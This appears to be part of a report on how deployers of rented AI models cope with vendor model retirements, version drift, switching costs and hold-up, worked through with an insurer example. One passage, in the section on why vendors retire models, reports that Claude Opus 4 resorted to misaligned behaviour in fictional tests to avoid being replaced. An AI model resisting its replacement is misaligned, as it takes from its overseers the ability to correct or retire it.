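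TuneLab is good evidence that a vendor can learn from customers without collecting their data. It is weaker evidence about correction, because its main purpose is to improve models generally, not to repair a fault that one customer has found. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* says the catch is that customers help improve Lilly's own models. The drug firms in the other project have a similar worry about their rivals. BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than Big Tech infrastructure* (2026) says it is an open question how far companies will let others benefit from their most valuable data.

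### Who starts, accepts and undoes a round

All these techniques control who can see the data or the weights, but none of them by itself gives the deployer a say in what happens to the model. In federated averaging, the server selects the participants and distributes the result, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that participants still have to place some trust in the server. If the vendor runs the server, it can change or abandon a repair that the insurer helped make.

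| Technique | Who starts a round | Who accepts the result | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Whoever runs the server | The server's operator for the shared model, each participant for its own copy | Anyone who kept an earlier copy |
| Offsite-tuning | The vendor, by supplying the outer layers and emulator | The vendor, which assembles the finished model | The vendor |
| Protected hardware | Both sides, if each has to release a key | Whoever receives the output under the agreed program | Whoever runs the resulting model, usually the vendor |

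A deployer can refuse to take part in another round, but it can't take back what the model has already learnt from its data. With secure aggregation, the vendor can't subtract one insurer's contribution either. If insurer A discovered that its reviewers had mislabelled 1,000 cases, the vendor wouldn't know how much of the +0.01 to remove. A could reveal its old update if it had kept it, but later rounds would have built on the mistake. The safest remedy would be to go back to the model from before A's update and repeat the training without it, though B and C would lose their improvements for a while.

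The drug companies have more control than TuneLab's customers. According to Apheris, each company decides which computations may run on its data, and the participating companies own the resulting weights. They can test each new version against their own benchmarks and keep using an earlier one if they prefer it. In TuneLab, Lilly combines the updates and redistributes the improved model, according to Drug Discovery News.

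Both projects use federated learning and the same Nvidia software, so the difference comes from ownership and contracts. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) advises companies that run their data through somebody else's model to specify in the contract what the model's owner may keep or learn. For joint repairs, the contract should also require the vendor to keep the previous version available until each insurer has tested the new one on its own test set. In the example, insurer C would have the most reason to insist on this, because its 6,000 cases pulled the weight down but the weight went up in the shared model.

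## Can a deployer refuse a change or switch vendors?

Few deployers can make a vendor keep an old model running until they have tested the new one. Most use models under standard terms that let the vendor decide how long each version stays available. A deployer can put off a new model by pinning the old one, but only until the vendor retires it. The deployer can also switch vendors, though switching may cost more than putting up with the fault in the model.

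### When a pinned version ends

Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google sometimes answers such requests with a different model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and 56 days later it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the redirect in its changelog on the day it took effect.

A customer that missed the announcement would have kept getting answers, but from a model that behaved differently. In Facchini's startup experiment, the premium for founders from elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations with the old model and 0.61 with the new one. The premium for female founders rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Facchini ran each model only once, so some of the difference may be noise.

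A failed request is at least hard to miss, which suits a small insurer whose staff can process the claims themselves for a few days. The large insurer couldn't replace the model that quickly, so a redirect would suit it better, provided it had already tested the new model.

Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud can choose whether a retired model is upgraded automatically or stops working, but they can't always test the upgrade in the region where they will use it. In March 2026 Azure replaced two 2024 versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in eight regions whose regional service had never offered GPT-5.1. Microsoft normally makes a replacement available on its global service about 90 days before it retires a model, but an insurer that has to keep its claims in one region might not be able to test the replacement there with real claims.

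### Notice periods in 43 passages

Facchini also examined what vendors promise, coding 43 passages from the public documents of six companies: OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. For generally available models, the stated notice before retirement ranged from none to six months. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes, and every contract let the company change or discontinue the service. OpenAI's terms let a customer end the contract if functionality falls materially, but they don't give the customer a right to keep using the old model.

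The notice periods appear in documentation, which a company can edit at any time. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page committed the company to at least six months' notice and guaranteed that models would stay available for at least a year after launch, but Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice.

In two cases, Facchini could compare the notice a company promised before retiring a model with the notice it gave. Both companies had promised six months and gave three. Mistral announced in February 2026 that it would retire Mistral Large 2411, and did so in May. OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

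OpenAI's current list shows that it gave the full six months for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, but only three for GPT-4o. The table combines Facchini's findings with the vendors' current pages, including AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised variants | GPT-5: six months. GPT-4.1: three months |
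| Mistral | Six months | Mistral Large 2411: three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | None | Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected on the day of the announcement |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: Facchini found only a removal date |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and a reminder at least 60 days before | GPT-4o (May 2024 version): upgraded at retirement |
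| AWS | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | Applies to models launched since 7 September 2026 |

Facchini coded the passages alone, with a language model's help, and read only public documents. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, as the US government did when it secured access to successor models before a switch. The finding therefore applies to the terms ordinary customers get.

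Version drift usually comes with no date. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter an unchanged model's output. Facchini found one dated example. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which applied even to a customer that had pinned the model.

### Why vendors retire models

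Vendors retire old models mainly because capacity is limited. A vendor has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive chips even if few customers use it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number of models served. In September 2026 Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users to ensure it had enough capacity for existing ones. OpenAI told customers in an email, quoted in *Deprecation notice*, that retiring old models would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

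Vendors also say that newer models are safer. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at short notice if it finds a security problem, and a deployer should want it to have that right. But retirement also has safety drawbacks. Anthropic reports that in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to misaligned behaviour to avoid replacement when it had no other option. It also acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. Retirement also takes away older models that deployers need to trace faults.

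The cost of keeping an old model running is a better reason to charge more for it than to withdraw it from everyone. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, and Anthropic keeps the weights of every publicly released model, so it could bring one back. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after its retirement in January 2026, partly because many users and researchers found it compelling.

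Customers can sometimes pressure a vendor into delaying a model's withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred it. It removed the model again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). These users could see what they were losing and complained in public. An insurer is unlikely to campaign publicly to keep a pinned model that makes slightly fewer mistakes than its successor.

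### What ties a deployer to one model

A deployer gradually fits its whole system to the model it rents. Its staff adjust the prompt until the answers look right, and its software requires answers in a particular form. Walter (2026), a lawyer, adds in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* that companies also train employees and build workflows for their own customers around the model. Walter thinks the risk is greatest for startups, which can become dependent on a vendor before anyone notices.

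Even moving to the same vendor's next model can break a deployer's software. Anthropic's newest API version rejects requests that set the temperature, and Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. This restriction also rules out the border-input test, one of the cheap ways to detect hidden changes, because it needs a temperature close to zero.

Some organisations would struggle even to list the AI systems they would have to move. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks, which found that fewer than half had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI.

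An adapter is the hardest part to move to another vendor. OpenAI is closing its self-serve training, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a service that still trains adapters for Gemini. The customer can't download the tuned model, according to a reply in *Download a fine tuned model* on Google's developer forum, although it could download one based on Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Even a downloadable adapter would work only with the base model it was trained on, so the insurer would have to train again at the new vendor, using the same examples.

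Moving to another host can give a deployer more time. Microsoft will run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own, and still lets existing customers train new ones. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are older models. These customers evidently found it hard to move, or saw no reason to.

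There is better evidence on how a migration changes a model's behaviour than on what it costs. Facchini compared four models with their successors, which is in effect a study of four migrations. The gap in investment between founders from elite and other universities fell from about €32,000 to €21,000 when Google's model was replaced by its successor. With OpenAI's models the gap rose from about €13,000 to €25,000, though the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An insurer moving to a new model can't tell in advance whether a fault it has measured will grow or shrink, so it has to test the new model on its own claims. That testing is a large part of the cost of migrating.

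### When switching pays

Suppose the insurer's 60 extra wrongful denials a day cost it $50 each in complaints and appeals, or $3,000 a day. Moving to another vendor would cost $1.2 million for new prompts, software, testing, contracts and staff training. If the other vendor's model didn't have the fault, the switch would pay for itself after

$1,200,000 ÷ $3,000 = 400 days.

The new model may not last that long. Anthropic promises to keep its newest models available for about a year after launch. The last five Claude models it retired or scheduled for retirement have lifespans of 365 to 447 days, counted from the date in their names, and three have less than 400. An insurer that took three months to move to a model guaranteed for a year would have 275 days left, enough to save $825,000. The saving could continue if the next model was also free of the fault, but the insurer would have to pay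 for another round of testing to find out.

This calculation counts only the insurer's own costs. If each wrongful denial does $1,000 of harm in total, as in the earlier example, claimants bear the other $950. The total harm is then $60,000 a day, and switching would be worthwhile after 20 days.

| Case | Cost of switching | Saving per day | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer counts only its own costs | $1,200,000 | $3,000 | 400 |
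| Harm to claimants included | $1,200,000 | $60,000 | 20 |
| Old model is retiring, and moving to its successor would cost $400,000 anyway | $800,000 extra | $3,000 | 267 |
| Insurer has a tested fallback | $150,000 | $3,000 | 50 |
| Small insurer with 100 claims a day | $120,000 | $30 | 4,000 |

The same gap affects decisions other than switching. The workaround of having staff decide the injury claims costs $20,000 a day, which is worth paying to prevent $60,000 of harm but not to avoid $3,000 of complaints. An insurer that counts only its own costs would neither switch nor use the workaround, and could defend both decisions to its shareholders. Making it pay claimants for wrongful denials would change both decisions without any change to the model.

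The small insurer is in the worst position. The fault causes 0.6 wrongful denials a day there, so even a move that cost a tenth as much would take 11 years to pay off. For the large insurer, the cheapest time to switch vendors is when its current model is retired, because it has to pay for a migration then anyway. It should therefore test a rival vendor's model whenever it tests a successor.

### Hold-up and ownership

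A vendor that knows a customer can't easily leave has less reason to help. Suppose the vendor could fix the filter for $100,000. The repair is worth about $1.1 million a year to the insurer, and leaving would cost $1.2 million. The vendor could therefore ask for far more than the repair costs. If the two split the first year's gain evenly, the insurer would pay almost $600,000 to remove a fault the vendor introduced. In practice, the vendor might ask for nothing and leave the request at the bottom of its list.

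Economists call this problem hold-up. One party spends money that is only useful in a particular relationship, and the other then uses the cost of leaving to get better terms. Contracts can't fully prevent this because they can't cover every situation in advance. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which Hart and John Moore extended in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). In this theory, the owner of an asset is whoever has the right to make decisions about it that the contract doesn't cover. The insurer's contract may fix a price and a retention period, but it doesn't mention a filter for medical words, so the vendor decides what to do about it.

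Ownership matters in this theory because it affects what people are willing to invest. Suppose the insurer could spend $300,000 on tools for finding this model's faults, and the tools would be worth $500,000, but only with this model. If the insurer expects the vendor to capture half of that benefit in the next price negotiation, it expects to get back $250,000 and lose $50,000, so it won't build the tools. If it owned the model, it would keep the full $500,000 and build them. But the vendor would then have less reason to invest in improving the model. Under this theory, the party whose investment matters more should be the owner.

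Hart and Moore went further, concluding that one party should own both assets if each is useless without the other. When ownership is split, neither party can use its asset without the other's agreement. Giving both assets to one party protects that party's investment, and the other loses nothing because its asset was worthless alone. If correction requires both operational data and weights, this seems to favour either a deployer that holds the weights or a vendor that takes over the claims business.

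But the theory only partly fits this case. Repairing how this model handles this insurer's claims requires both the insurer's data and the vendor's weights. For other purposes each is useful alone, because the vendor sells the same weights to thousands of customers and the insurer can test any model on its reviewed claims. Switching costs largely determine how much the two depend on each other. If the insurer could change vendors in a week, it would have little reason to want the weights.

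Weights also differ from the factories and machines that the theory usually covers, because a vendor can hand over a copy and keep its own. But a copy may not make the insurer independent of the vendor. An insurer that can run the model but can't retrain it still needs the people who can, and it can't own their skill.

The theory's biggest omission here is the claimant, since the theory compares arrangements only by the value they create for the parties who bargain. The insurer and the vendor might reasonably agree that a problem costing them $3,000 a day can wait. The other $57,000 a day falls on claimants, who weren't part of the negotiation. Common ownership wouldn't help them unless the owner had to pay for their losses.

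### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU has tried to make switching vendors easier. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets customers of "data processing services" begin a switch with no more than two months' notice. The old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running in the meantime. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

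The Act defines these services as on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with demand. The definition was written with cloud computing in mind and doesn't mention AI models. A model that a vendor serves through an API fits it fairly well, but the vendor could argue that its customers are buying answers rather than computing resources.

Even if the Act covers rented models, it would remove only a small part of the insurer's $1.2 million. The insurer could take its inputs, outputs and related records with it, but not the vendor's trade secrets, which include the weights and perhaps the adapter. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, must help customers get equivalent results from a new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. These requirements don't make another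 company's model treat injury claims the same way, and most of the money goes toward checking whether it does. The switching rules also don't stop a vendor from retiring a model the customer wants to keep.

### Fallbacks and common interfaces

A deployer can do more for itself by preparing to switch vendors before it needs to. Zava recommends a "warm fallback", a second model ready to take over, and warns that notice of a model's retirement is of little use to a buyer that has no tests of its own. The insurer could run its nightly test set on a second vendor's model as well as its current one. If the 500 daily injury claims are the ones going wrong, it could move only those at first.

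Preparing a fallback also improves the insurer's bargaining position, so it can be worth paying for even if the insurer never uses it. If switching costs only $150,000, the vendor can't charge more than that for the repair, however much the repair is worth.

A fallback is most obviously useful when a model becomes unavailable without notice. A government order made Anthropic's Fable models unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and customers with no alternative had to do without them for 19 days.

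The insurer has to keep the fallback model up to date, because the second vendor also changes and retires its models. It also has to trust a second company with claimants' data or test on invented claims. The two models may share a fault. Facchini found the elite premium in all five companies' models, so a fund that switched vendors to escape that bias would probably have found it in the new model too.

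Many tools can translate one vendor's request format into another's, so the insurer's engineers don't have to rewrite every call when they switch vendors. But the new model may still format its answers differently or interpret a policy exclusion more strictly.

The insurer should also keep its prompts and test cases on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts and its model-testing tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same day. A company using Evals to compare Sonnet 4.5 with possible replacements would have lost the old model and the tests at once.
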